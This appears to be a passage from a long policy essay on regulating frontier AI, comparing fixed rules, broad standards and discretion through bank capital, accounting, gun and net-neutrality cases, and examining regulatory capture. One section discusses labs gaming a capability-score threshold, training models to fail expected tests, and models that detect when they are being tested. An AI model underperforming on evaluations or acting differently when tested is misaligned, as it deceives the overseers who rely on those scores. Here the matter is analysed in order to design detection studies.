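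The commitments are voluntary. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A lab could meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor and giving a few employees new job titles. It would have kept the same promise as a lab that spent far more to give its auditor full access and act on the findings. The January standards could make a bigger difference, but only if they require something the companies were not already doing.

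### Licensing or an emergency response

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these measures add up to licensing. Adam Conner, who wrote it, accepts that no single step created such a system, but argues that together the measures let the administration decide what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it. Dean Ball, who made a similar argument in June, called the suspension "simply cartoonish", according to Steptoe.

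The best evidence for this view is testimony by Kessler, the head of BIS. A House member asked him whether the government could make the next lab come forward if it was unwilling. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's procedure. Labs may be formally free to refuse the review, but his answer implied that BIS could restrict their models if they did.

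The administration's supporters can accept most of these facts and still defend its actions. Officials had learned of a possible danger in a model that anyone could use, and they had no law designed for the situation. The export lawyer Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, makes this case for acting first and settling the technical arguments later. Waiting for certainty could have been much worse than acting early if the weakness had proved as serious as Sacks believed. Even Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

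The delays were also short. If each model would have earned $10 million a day, as in the earlier invented example, 18 days would have cost Anthropic $180 million and 13 days would have cost OpenAI $130 million. A successful attack on a power grid could cost far more. But these sums exclude the harm to security, because the organisations using Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in their systems lost access to it for two weeks.

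The process could have been bad even if the danger was real. Rasser similarly argues that even sound technical evidence requires a structured process and a proportionate remedy. The lack of a structured process also makes the government's motives harder to judge, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting.

The June suspension is good evidence that officials with wide discretion can act quickly, but much weaker evidence that their discretion makes labs invest in safety. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards. It had also reportedly obtained the government's approval, but Fable was suspended after three days anyway. Rivals might conclude that they need either even better safeguards or better relations with Lutnick. Altman expected OpenAI's next release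 to go more smoothly because the company now understood the process, which is consistent with either conclusion.

Two releases under one administration can't settle the matter, especially as nobody knows what would have happened if Fable had stayed online. Some of the faults may also come from the lack of a statute rather than from discretion. Bank supervisors rely heavily on judgement too, but they usually give a bank time to fix a problem. Anthropic's side says officials gave the company 90 minutes to take Fable offline.

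## Do precise rules produce compliance or evasion?

Anthropic and OpenAI might well have preferred a published test score to the negotiations of summer 2026. People who favour fixed rules expect a lab with a clear target to do the work needed to meet it. Braithwaite and others who favour broad standards expect the lab to look for the cheapest way to meet it, which may be legal but do nothing to reduce the danger. Companies in other industries have done both, sometimes in response to the same law.

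### German banks that measured their own risk

The most detailed evidence comes from bank capital rules. Basel I, an international agreement of 1988, required banks to hold €8 of capital for every €100 of unsecured loans to companies, however risky the borrower. Critics soon pointed out that this encouraged banks to lend to riskier companies, because those loans paid more interest and required no extra capital.

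Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, was meant to fix this by linking capital to risk. A bank could keep the flat charge, or it could estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year and put that estimate into a formula. The formula was precise, but the most important number in it came from the bank's own models. Supervisors had to approve each model, and the bank had to show it had already used the model internally for at least three years.

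Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, conclude that banks used this system to lower their capital requirements. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in their data chose to use models, but these were the largest banks and made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years each of these banks had some loans whose estimates determined its capital requirement and others whose estimates it reported but did not yet affect that requirement.

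A company that defaults on one loan normally counts as defaulting on all of them, so two banks that lend to the same company should estimate about the same risk of default. In the 2021 version of their paper, Behn and colleagues found that risk estimates for the same company in the same year were 22% to 29% lower when the estimates determined the bank's required capital than when they did not. For a typical borrower, correcting the estimate would have raised the required capital from €5.19 to about €6 for every €100 of unsecured lending.

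The estimates were also too low compared with what happened later. For loans under the new system, actual defaults exceeded the banks' predictions in every year from 2008 to 2012. For the loans still waiting to join it, predictions were about right in 2008 and slightly too pessimistic afterwards. The largest errors were among the supposedly safest borrowers:

| Reported chance of default | How many times higher actual defaults were | Capital per €100, using reported risk | Capital per €100, using actual defaults |
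|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

A small reduction in the risk estimate saves a bank the most capital on safe borrowers, because the formula is steepest for them. Banks with little spare capital also reported lower risks than better-capitalised banks did for the same company. Using actual default rates would have increased the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by about €34.7 billion, or 76%.

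Banks underestimated defaults mostly on new loans. They do not seem to have changed old estimates, which supervisors would probably have noticed. For loans made in the year after the reform, banks underestimated defaults in 2009 by about 0.8 percentage points more than for loans made in the year before it. Loan officers know things about a company that don't appear in its accounts, such as how good its managers are. Behn and colleagues suggest, without accusing anyone of fraud, that banks had less reason to record bad news of this kind once it cost them capital.

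An innocent explanation is possible. If several banks compete for a borrower, the one with the most optimistic model will tend to offer the best terms and win the loan, so optimistic estimates will end up in the data even if nobody has shaded anything. But banks charged higher interest on the loans under the new system, at 8.8% on average against 7.9%, which suggests that they knew these loans were risky. (The researchers had to infer the interest rates, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.)

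Supporters of standards can cite this study as evidence that a very precise formula produced a great deal of false precision. Supporters of rules can reply that the trouble came from the discretion the formula gave banks, and Behn and colleagues favour simpler rules that give banks less discretion. Banks that could estimate more of the formula's inputs had lower capital requirements and higher losses, although the researchers did not have enough data to test this difference rigorously.

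I think the rules side has the stronger argument, but only on the point that a company shouldn't supply the number that determines its own obligations. Banks had nothing to estimate under the old flat charge, but they could still game it by choosing riskier customers.

Supervisors approved every one of these models and missed the pattern for years. They examined hundreds of models one at a time and did not see the interest rates. The approved models were also slightly better than the others at identifying which companies would default. A supervisor who checked only whether a model ranked borrowers sensibly would have been satisfied, even though its estimates of default risk were too low overall.

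### Finance chiefs and the 75% line

Rules and standards can be compared more directly in accounting, because researchers can give people the same case under both. For decades, American companies had to record a lease as a debt if it covered at least 75% of the equipment's life, among other tests. A company that wanted to look less indebted could sign a lease for 74%. International standards used a looser test, which was whether the lease covered the major part of the equipment's life.

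*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports two experiments in which chief financial officers classified a lease. Those given the less precise standard were less likely to choose the aggressive treatment that made the company's accounts look better. They also agreed with one another more, much as the Australian nursing-home inspectors did when applying their 31 broad standards.

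The officers were probably worried about defending their choice. Someone who complies with a 75% threshold can cite it if a regulator objects, while someone who stretches the phrase "major part" has to persuade the regulator. A strong audit committee (the group of directors who oversee a company's accounts) made officers less aggressive under the precise standard, but made no difference under the vague one.

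Companies have behaved similarly outside the laboratory. Hunter, Rose and colleagues, in *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, cite research on how companies responded when American rule-makers first required them to put one type of lease on the balance sheet. Companies that had relied heavily on that type signed far fewer such leases and more of the type that stayed off the balance sheet.

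Hunter and colleagues repeated the lease experiment with 135 experienced preparers of accounts, more than half of them chief financial officers, and varied how the imaginary company rewarded its managers. When the rewards favoured short-term results, the preparers again produced more cautious accounts under the vague standard, but when the rewards favoured long-term performance, they were more cautious under the precise one. Hunter and colleagues explain the reversal by arguing that people with long-term rewards worry less about the regulator and more about what their employer wants.

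This matters for AI labs because their incentives could point either way. A manager whose bonus depends on launching before a rival resembles the short-term group and might treat a score of 30 as permission to stop working on safety, while someone who can't sell their shares for ten years may not. The experiments can't show how large either effect would be with billions of dollars at stake, since the participants were deciding about a made-up lease and nobody was going to investigate them.

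Vagueness also seems to help only when the facts are unclear. In another experiment that Hunter and colleagues describe, participants saw a picture that could be a duck or a rabbit and earned more for calling it a rabbit. When the picture was fairly clear, precise and vague instructions produced the same answers. When it was ambiguous, fewer people given vague instructions called it a rabbit. But vague standards are harder to enforce, as Schantl and Wagenhofer (2021) assume in the mathematical model in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, and weak enforcement matters because having to justify a decision does little to deter a finance chief who expects no one to ask.

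### Northern Rock

Britain's financial regulator in 2007, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), relied on broad standards, such as a duty to take reasonable care to manage a firm responsibly, and asked firms very few questions. Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, got much of its money by borrowing on financial markets. Those markets froze that summer, and in September the Bank of England had to rescue the lender with emergency loans.

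Eighteen months earlier, an FSA panel had decided that Northern Rock needed only the lightest supervision. It extended the gap between major risk reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). The FSA later asked its internal auditors to examine its supervision of the bank between January 2005 and August 2007. According to *FSA Weak Report on Northern Rock* (2008), they found that supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers about the weakness of the business model as markets changed, that too few people were supervising the bank, and that the FSA's managers had not checked the quality of the work. *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms* adds that nobody kept a record of some key meetings.

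The FSA's board confirmed its support for "more principles-based regulation" and repeated that a firm's own board and managers were mainly responsible for keeping it sound, as Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Moves to Enhance Supervision* reports. This conclusion suited the FSA, which was reviewing itself, but the failings on the list are mostly failures to do the work of supervision. Enforcing a detailed rulebook would also have required someone to read Northern Rock's accounts.

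Even so, a precise limit on short-term borrowing would have depended less on how actively supervisors did their job. Northern Rock did face a rule on capital, and it met that rule. In June 2007 the FSA even approved its use of the Basel II models, and the bank announced a larger dividend the following month. The capital rule didn't measure the danger from short-term borrowing, and the FSA had hardly anyone enforcing the broad duty that covered it.

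It is uncertain whether better supervision would have saved Northern Rock. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, admitted that the supervision had been unacceptable but called its effect on the outcome "impossible to judge" (quoted in Langton, 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*). One bank is weak evidence against broad standards in general, but the case is consistent with that of the Texas thrifts, which also took more risk when there were few supervisors to stop them.

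### Counting features on a gun

In 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale of semiautomatic "assault weapons" for ten years. A semiautomatic gun fires one bullet for each pull of the trigger and reloads itself. The law banned 18 models and variations by name, along with exact copies, and set a test for other guns. A semiautomatic rifle with a detachable magazine was banned if it had at least two of five features: a folding stock, a protruding pistol grip, a bayonet mount, a flash hider (or a barrel threaded for one) and a grenade launcher.

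Anyone could apply this test by looking at the gun, and manufacturers used it to design legal versions of banned guns. Colt sold a version of its AR-15 rifle without the flash hider, threaded barrel or bayonet mount, but kept the pistol grip because the ban allowed one feature. Intratec replaced its TEC-9 pistol with the AB-10 (for "after ban"), which was the same gun without the threaded barrel and barrel shroud. *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004) notes that the features had little to do with how the weapons worked. Opponents of the ban similarly called the features largely cosmetic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban*.

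Production figures show how differently the two kinds of weapon fared:

| Change in US production | 1990–91 to 1993–94 | 1993–94 to 1996–97 | 1996–97 to 1999–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault rifles and their legal versions | +81% | −51% | +156% |
| All rifles | +22% | +8% | +18% |
| Assault pistols and their legal versions | +69% | −80% | −35% |
| All handguns | +47% | −47% | −10% |

Manufacturers hurried to build guns before the ban took effect, because the law exempted guns already made. After a few slow years, the redesigned rifles sold very well, and companies made more of them in 1999 than in 1994. The Violence Policy Center's *New Study Reveals More Than 40 Gunmakers Currently Marketing Assault Weapons* (2004) estimated that makers had marketed more than a million such "post-ban" weapons. The Center campaigned for a stricter law, but its estimate is consistent with the production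 figures.

Buyers of pistols were less willing to accept the legal versions, and Intratec went out of business after 1999. Accounts of the ban as a simple case of evasion can miss this. Before the ban, assault weapons made up only about 2% of guns used in crime, and most of those were pistols. Koper and colleagues studied six cities, where assault weapons' share of gun crimes fell by between 17% and 72% after the ban. They found that the fall came mainly from pistols, with no clear decline for rifles.

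The law also banned new magazines holding more than ten rounds. That limit was as precise as the features test, but it applied to capacity, which affects how many people a gunman can shoot without reloading. Magazines made for the redesigned guns had to comply. The limit still failed to reduce the use of large magazines in crime through at least the late 1990s, because Congress had exempted existing ones. Americans already owned about 25 million, and importers brought in another 4.7 million old ones from 1995 to 2000.

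Precision was only part of the problem, because Congress also chose features that manufacturers could remove cheaply and exempted a huge existing stock. An earlier draft had covered "substantial substitutes" for the named guns, which might have applied to the AB-10, but Congress dropped that clause to win votes.

Imported guns faced a vaguer test. Since 1968, they have had to be suitable for "sporting purposes". In 1989 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) decided that a foreign semiautomatic rifle with any of several military features failed that test. Importers removed the features, and imports of rifles that could still take large military magazines rose from about 19,000 in 1991 to 191,000 in 1993. In 1998 the Clinton administration made the ability to take those magazines a disqualifying feature too, which stopped imports of another 58 models. Officials closed the gap without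 a new statute, but it took them nine years, and a trade embargo on Chinese guns had already cut these imports by almost 90% in 1994.

### When an agency can stretch a definition

When a new product falls just outside an old definition, an agency may try to reinterpret the definition to cover it. Two recent Supreme Court decisions on guns suggest when American courts will allow this.

*Garland v. Cargill* (2024) concerned bump stocks, which replace the part of a rifle that rests against the shoulder and let the rest of the gun slide back and forth. The shooter holds the trigger finger still and keeps pushing the gun forward, so the trigger hits the finger again after each recoil. The rifle can then fire hundreds of rounds a minute, almost like a machine gun.

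Federal law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". In 2006, ATF applied this definition to an early bump stock, which used a spring to push the gun forward, and classified it as a machine gun. Manufacturers then sold bump stocks without the spring, and ATF agreed on more than ten occasions that these were legal. After a gunman used bump stocks to kill dozens of people in Las Vegas in 2017, ATF reclassified them as machine guns. The Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that ATF could not do this, because the trigger still moved once for each shot, even though the effect was similar. Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that a rifle with a bump stock should count as a machine gun because it works like one.

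ATF won the next case, *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), by seven votes to two. Companies were selling kits of gun parts without serial numbers or background checks, arguing that a box of parts was not a firearm. Police asked ATF to trace about 1,600 of the resulting "ghost guns" in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire. The Court pointed to a kit that a beginner had turned into a working pistol in 21 minutes, and held that the law could cover kits like that. It did not decide how much work a kit could require and still count as a firearm.

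The machine-gun definition describes a mechanism, which a clever designer can avoid. The 1968 definition depends on what someone could easily do with the product, so it still applied when the product changed. But that flexibility means a seller whose kit takes eight hours to assemble doesn't know whether the kit is legal.

If an AI law covered only models trained with at least a certain amount of compute, an agency would have trouble extending it to a smaller model trained on a bigger one's answers. The agency would have a stronger case for covering the smaller model if the law applied to any model that someone could "readily" modify to pass a threshold on a hacking test. Clear drafting matters more than it used to, because two weeks after *Cargill* the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws.

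### Three bans and a catch-all for the internet

The 2015 Open Internet Order from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, combined precise rules with a general standard. The rules banned internet providers from blocking lawful websites, slowing particular kinds of traffic ("throttling"), or taking payment to give some traffic priority. The order also set a general conduct standard, under which providers could not "unreasonably interfere with or unreasonably disadvantage" users or the companies trying to reach them. The FCC would apply that standard case by case, using a list of seven factors that it described as incomplete.

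The catch-all was meant for practices that the bans had missed, and one such practice, "zero-rating", already existed. A mobile company zero-rates a service by exempting it from a customer's monthly data limit. This can benefit customers, who get free video, but it can also hurt competition if the company exempts only its own video service or charges rivals for the same treatment. The FCC chose neither to ban nor to approve zero-rating.

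T-Mobile launched Binge On, a zero-rated video programme, in November 2015. Tom Wheeler, the FCC's chairman, praised it as innovative, but a month later the FCC wrote to T-Mobile, AT&T and Comcast to ask about their programmes. In January 2017, FCC staff reported that the AT&T and Verizon programmes probably harmed competition. Each company favoured its own video service, and any fee that service paid stayed within the corporate group, while rivals had to pay an outside company. The staff had few worries about T-Mobile, which charged video services nothing and let any that qualified join.

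President Trump took office nine days after the report came out and made Ajit Pai chairman. On 3 February the FCC closed the inquiries into all three mobile companies and withdrew the report. Neither the order's wording nor the programmes had changed. Later that year the FCC voted to repeal the order.

A company trying in good faith to follow the general standard would have learned almost nothing from this. A federal appeals court had held in 2016 that the standard was clear enough to be lawful, but a standard must be much clearer than that to help a company plan a product.

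The effect of the three bans is harder to judge. They were in force for only three years, and providers had already promised not to do some of what they prohibited. The bans on blocking and throttling were also less precise than they looked, because they had an exception for "reasonable network management". In January 2016 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that T-Mobile's Binge On programme slowed video even from services that had not joined it. T-Mobile called this video optimisation and said customers could turn it off. The FCC never ruled on whether it was throttling.

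California's 2018 net neutrality law specifically prohibited charging websites for zero-rating, a practice that had survived the FCC's general standard. Soon after the state became free to enforce the law in 2021, AT&T ended its sponsored-data programme nationwide, citing the law. A regulator that knows exactly which conduct it wants to stop can evidently stop it with a short, precise rule, though it may need to watch the market for several years before it knows.

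### A rule built on a test score

Precise rules failed in these cases when a company supplied the measurement, as the German banks did, or could easily change the thing being measured, as the gun makers did. Vague rules failed when nobody pressed Northern Rock for answers, and when the answer about zero-rating depended on who chaired the FCC. A rule that lets a lab release any model scoring 30 or less on the government's hacking test could avoid the problems of vague rules, but it would be badly exposed to labs reporting their own scores or easily altering a model to score lower.

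A lab that ran the test itself would make many small choices about elicitation, such as how many attempts the model gets, and each might be defensible. But suppose a model would score 38 under the best conditions, and the lab makes five choices that each lower the score by 5%. The reported score is about 29, and the lab may release the model without anyone having lied. Something similar seems to have happened with the loan officers' bad news.

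Having the government run the test would take most of those choices away from the lab, but the lab could still train its model to fail the expected problems, and some models can already detect when they are being tested. Switching to a compute threshold, which is easier to measure, wouldn't rule out evasion either, because labs could miscount their compute. Using problems the lab has never seen would help more, because the easiest way for a model to do badly on unpredictable problems is probably to become worse at hacking or to refuse to do it.

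The gun ban shows the risk of rules that count safety measures instead of measuring danger. A law might require every model to have a filter for harmful requests, a published test report and a named safety officer. A lab could meet all three requirements with a filter that blocks almost nothing. Like the bayonet mount, these measures are easy for an inspector to see and for a company to add or remove.

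A law would also need to specify how it treats near-copies. If a lab slightly retrains a model so that its score falls from 31 to 29, just below the threshold, the new model may be safer, or it may be a near-copy that evades the rule, as the AB-10 pistol was of the banned TEC-9. A clause covering substantial substitutes would let a regulator investigate which it is. Exempting models already on the market would create another problem, since labs would have a reason to rush out their most capable models before the law took effect, as gun makers did in 1994.

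A score could still work well as a trigger for closer examination, because a lab would gain less by lowering its score from 38 to 29 if models scoring 20 also got some attention. It is much weaker as a guarantee of safety, and a lab under pressure to launch will be tempted to treat it as one.

### Evidence that would settle the matter

Nobody has yet run a study like the German one on AI labs. That study worked because banks reported the same kind of estimate both when something depended on it and when nothing did, and because the estimates could be checked against actual loan defaults. A government could recreate the first condition by requiring every lab to report scores on several dangerous abilities for a year, then attaching consequences to only some of them, chosen at random. Independent testers would measure all of the abilities with problems hidden from the labs. If the gap between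 the reported scores and the testers' scores grew only for the abilities that now had consequences, that would be strong evidence of gaming. If the testers' scores for those abilities fell along with the reported ones, the labs would be making their models safer in response to a precise rule, as its supporters would expect.

With five labs and perhaps ten releases a year, a small or moderate effect would take a long time to detect. Testers could measure each model more accurately by using many hidden problems, but that would not make it representative of other labs' models.

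The accounting experiments would be cheaper to repeat. Researchers could show the same invented test results to people who decide on releases at AI companies, giving half of the participants a fixed limit and the other half a duty of reasonable care. They could also vary whether a hypothetical bonus depends on this quarter's launch or on the company's record over ten years. If the reversal that Hunter and colleagues found appeared here too, a government choosing between rules and standards would first have to look at how labs pay their managers.

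The second half of the German study would be hard to repeat for AI, because the researchers used defaults to identify which estimates had been wrong, and there is no similar count of AI harms. Records of successful misuse would help, as would tests by outsiders months after release, when attackers have had time to find out what a model can do. A regulator could start collecting both now, before deciding which kind of law to write.

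## Do regulators end up serving the companies they oversee?

The supervisors who approved the German banks' models, and the officials who left Northern Rock alone, may have been short of time and information. Another possible explanation is regulatory capture, in which a regulator consistently favours the interests of the industry it oversees. Even officials who take no bribes, mean well and work hard can keep making decisions that suit the companies better than the public.

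### How capture happens

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the best-known explanation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A regulation often affects a few companies a great deal and each member of the public very little. Suppose a weak safety rule saves each of five labs $100 million a year and exposes 300 million people to extra risk worth $3 each. The public loses $900 million, more than the $500 million the labs gain, but no member of the public has enough at stake to hire a lobbyist. Stigler also thought that industries often ask for regulation, because a licensing requirement can keep competitors out.

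Regulators also depend on companies for information. An official who wants to know why a model failed a test will usually have to ask the lab, whose staff can choose how to explain the failure. Career prospects may matter too, since labs pay far more than governments, and an official who hopes to work for a lab has a reason not to annoy it. Officials who spend all day with a company's staff can also come to share their outlook, which is especially hard to detect because the agreement is sincere.

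Companies get their chance to influence officials at different moments under each design:

| Design | When companies can influence officials | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | While officials write or revise it, and when they decide whether to enforce it | The text |
| Broad standard | While officials write guidance and settle the first cases | The guidance and any court decisions |
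| Case-by-case discretion | At every release | The decision, often without the reasons |

A lab that gets a favourable number into a fixed rule may benefit for years, so lobbying is most worthwhile while officials are writing the rule. The labs' information advantage matters more under standards, because someone has to define "state of the art" and the labs know most about it. Officials' career hopes and the outlook they share with the labs probably do the most damage under discretion, where the same few officials deal with the same few labs on every release.

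In the earlier example of five labs and 40 releases over four years, each lab would get one good chance to influence a rule that lasts four years and eight chances to influence decisions about its own models. But a bad rule would affect all 40 releases, while a lenient decision would affect only one.

### Two sets of examiners for the same banks

Small American banks are an unusually good test of how differently officials can apply the same rules. Under a 1994 law, state and federal examiners take turns inspecting state-chartered banks every 12 or 18 months, using the same rating scale. The law fixes the timetable in advance, so whether a bank is in trouble doesn't determine when federal examiners inspect it, and any consistent difference between the two sets of ratings should come from the examiners.

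*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners partly offset this by upgrading banks more often. Banks also reported more bad loans and higher capital ratios when federal examiners were in charge. The main sample covered state banks with less than $10 billion in assets between 1996 and 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*.

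Lenient supervision seems to have been harmful. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and more of their banks could not repay the bailout money they took during the financial crisis. A bank was also more likely to fail later if its state examiners were much more lenient than its federal ones.

It is less clear that this was capture. In the abstract of a 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that industry capture could explain some of the differences between states. A year later, their explanation was that state examiners cared more about the local economy and had less money and expertise. Local unemployment explained more of the leniency than any other factor they tested. They found no support for corruption as an explanation, which they took to include hopes of a job in banking.

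A state examiner who is lenient with a local bank because unemployment is high may not care about pleasing bankers, but the bank benefits as much as it would from a captured examiner. The leniency also comes at a bad time, since state examiners were most lenient when local conditions were worst. An official could go easy on AI labs for similar reasons, believing that the country must stay ahead of China in AI or that investment in data centres is supporting the economy. Rules about outside jobs would not prevent this.

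Bank examiners score six things, including capital, earnings and the quality of management. State and federal examiners differed on all six, but most on management, which leaves the most to judgement. Opponents of discretion would predict this, but management is also difficult to assess, so part of the gap may reflect the states' shortage of skilled staff.

### The New York Fed and Silicon Valley Bank

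Some bank supervisors have described capture at their own agency. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to study what its supervisors had done wrong. Beim's 2009 report, as quoted in PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), found that a number of people thought supervisors had deferred too much to banks and so had been less forceful in finding and pursuing problems. One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

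Beim put the remark in a footnote. Senior officers asked him to take it out and, by his account, gave no argument for doing so. He refused. The report is good evidence that staff saw a problem and that some of their superiors were embarrassed by it, but interviews can't show how often deference changed a decision. Beim also blamed a culture that was too risk-averse to react quickly, which could have caused much the same delays without any sympathy for banks.

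Supervisors' slow reactions were a large part of the trouble at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. The bank grew from $71 billion in assets to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, from its own review of the failure, reports that supervisors rated the bank's management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021, although they repeatedly noted weaknesses in how it handled risk. In their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, they saw that rising interest rates could hurt the bank, but they issued no formal finding on this until November 2022. They were preparing a downgrade when depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day.

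Supervisors kept writing to Silicon Valley Bank about its problems but didn't make it fix them quickly enough. At the end of 2022, 31 of the 54 findings that the Federal Reserve had issued to the bank since 2019 were still open. Those 31 were about three times the average for similar banks, according to Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023).

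People disagree about why. The Federal Reserve's reviewers partly blamed a change of policy by its own leaders, who wanted to reduce the burden on banks and required supervisors to have more proof before acting. A witness disagreed, telling the House Oversight Committee (2023) that the supervisors had been assertive enough, but about the bank's procedures rather than the risks that destroyed it. The law firm Davis Polk says in *Silicon Valley Bank failure* that the Federal Reserve's inspector general did not blame a less assertive culture either.

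If the witness is right, bolder supervisors would mostly have produced more findings about paperwork. People who examine AI labs could easily make the same mistake, since it is much easier to check that a lab has a signed procedure for testing its models than that the tests work.

The Federal Reserve has since asked an outside firm, Starling, to re-examine the failure. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the aim as identifying shortcomings in supervision, not assigning blame. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators objected that the firm appeared to have close ties to Randal Quarles, the official who led the 2019 loosening of the rules. Democratic senators have also asked about reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, may have pressured or removed examiners after bank executives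 complained about them, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership*. These are allegations from political opponents. If they are true, banks could get a strict examiner removed by complaining, which would be quicker than winning the examiner over.

### Lawyers who change sides

The career explanation of capture predicts that officials who later join the industry will have been soft on it. But being tough may make an official more employable. A law firm that defends companies against a regulator wants people who know how the regulator builds a strong case, and an official can demonstrate that knowledge by building strong cases while in office.

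deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested the two predictions on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. They traced the careers of 336 SEC trial lawyers who had worked on 284 accounting cases between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study 58% were still at the SEC, 31% had left for private law firms, and the rest had gone elsewhere. Nearly all the cases ended in settlements, so winning was a poor measure of toughness. The researchers looked instead at the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the chief executive personally.

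SEC lawyers who later joined private firms had been at least as tough as those who did not, and those who joined firms specialising in SEC cases had been tougher still. Cases handled by lawyers whose later firms were at the 75th percentile of specialisation had 28% higher damages than cases handled by those whose firms were in the middle of the scale. They were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to include charges against the chief executive.

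On some measures, however, SEC lawyers who later joined specialist firms had been more lenient if they worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or if their new firm already employed many former SEC staff. These are the cases where one would expect a law firm to be paying for contacts.

The larger gap in the evidence is that the study only covers cases the SEC had already decided to bring. A lawyer who wanted to help a future employer could do so more discreetly by never bringing the case, and the SEC doesn't publish data on companies it investigated but didn't sue. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, made a similar point in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, saying that his group had found contacts between current and former staff long before cases reached litigation. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) calls the research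 on SEC staff careers inconclusive.

AI examiners would also have fewer potential employers than SEC lawyers do. An SEC lawyer can join any of dozens of law firms, most of which had nothing to do with the lawyer's old cases. An examiner who knows how to test frontier models has perhaps five obvious employers and may have examined all of them. A lab might still want to hire an examiner who found a serious flaw in its model, because its own safety team needs that skill, but it is less likely to want one who delayed its biggest launch by a month.

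### The labs and the unpublished framework

The review framework that the White House finished in August 2026 is the closest thing the United States has to a rulebook for frontier models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. A White House official told Axios that the government was also talking to "many more" companies. But *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials went through the framework, and that much of the industry did not know what was in it.

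Smaller labs and labs that publish their models' weights worried that customers would start to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Some companies that work with open models did not know whether they were allowed to submit one. A large lab could plan its next release around the draft while a smaller competitor was still working out whether the framework applied to it.

Officials had good reason to consult the big labs, which know how testing works and would be affected by the result. The reported terms also don't especially favor the labs, which seem unlikely to have asked for the limits on their own staff's access during the review. Nolan also notes that leaving out open models could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders.

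Outsiders can't settle the matter, because the government has published neither the draft nor the labs' comments. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in a post that Nolan quotes: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." American agencies normally have to publish a proposed binding rule and let anyone comment on it. A voluntary framework can avoid that procedure, so making this one voluntary removed an ordinary protection against capture.

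### Would an agency make capture worse?

Rasser thinks the June shutdown of Anthropic's models contradicts the usual objection to a new AI agency, that the industry would capture it or politicians would misuse it. Amazon's complaint reportedly reached the Treasury Secretary, but no trusted body existed to check it, so officials had to choose between one company's word and another's. Rasser calls a system in which unverified corporate claims determine public outcomes "the very definition of capture".

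That stretches the usual meaning of capture, which is a steady bias toward the regulated companies, because this was a single episode that hurt a leading lab. Amazon develops its own AI models, but as an investor in Anthropic it also stood to lose from the shutdown. Rasser's practical point is stronger than his definition. Officials who can't test a claim have to trust somebody, and they will often believe the companies with the best access to ministers.

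Rasser wants Congress to create a security review agency with its own emergency powers, proper funding and safeguards against capture. The funding may matter as much as the powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI before release, under which a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Developers could therefore release models without completed testing whenever CAISI lacked the staff to finish on time. Under such a law, a lab could try to weaken oversight by lobbying for a small CAISI budget, without seeking any change to the law itself.

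### The charge against Amodei's plan

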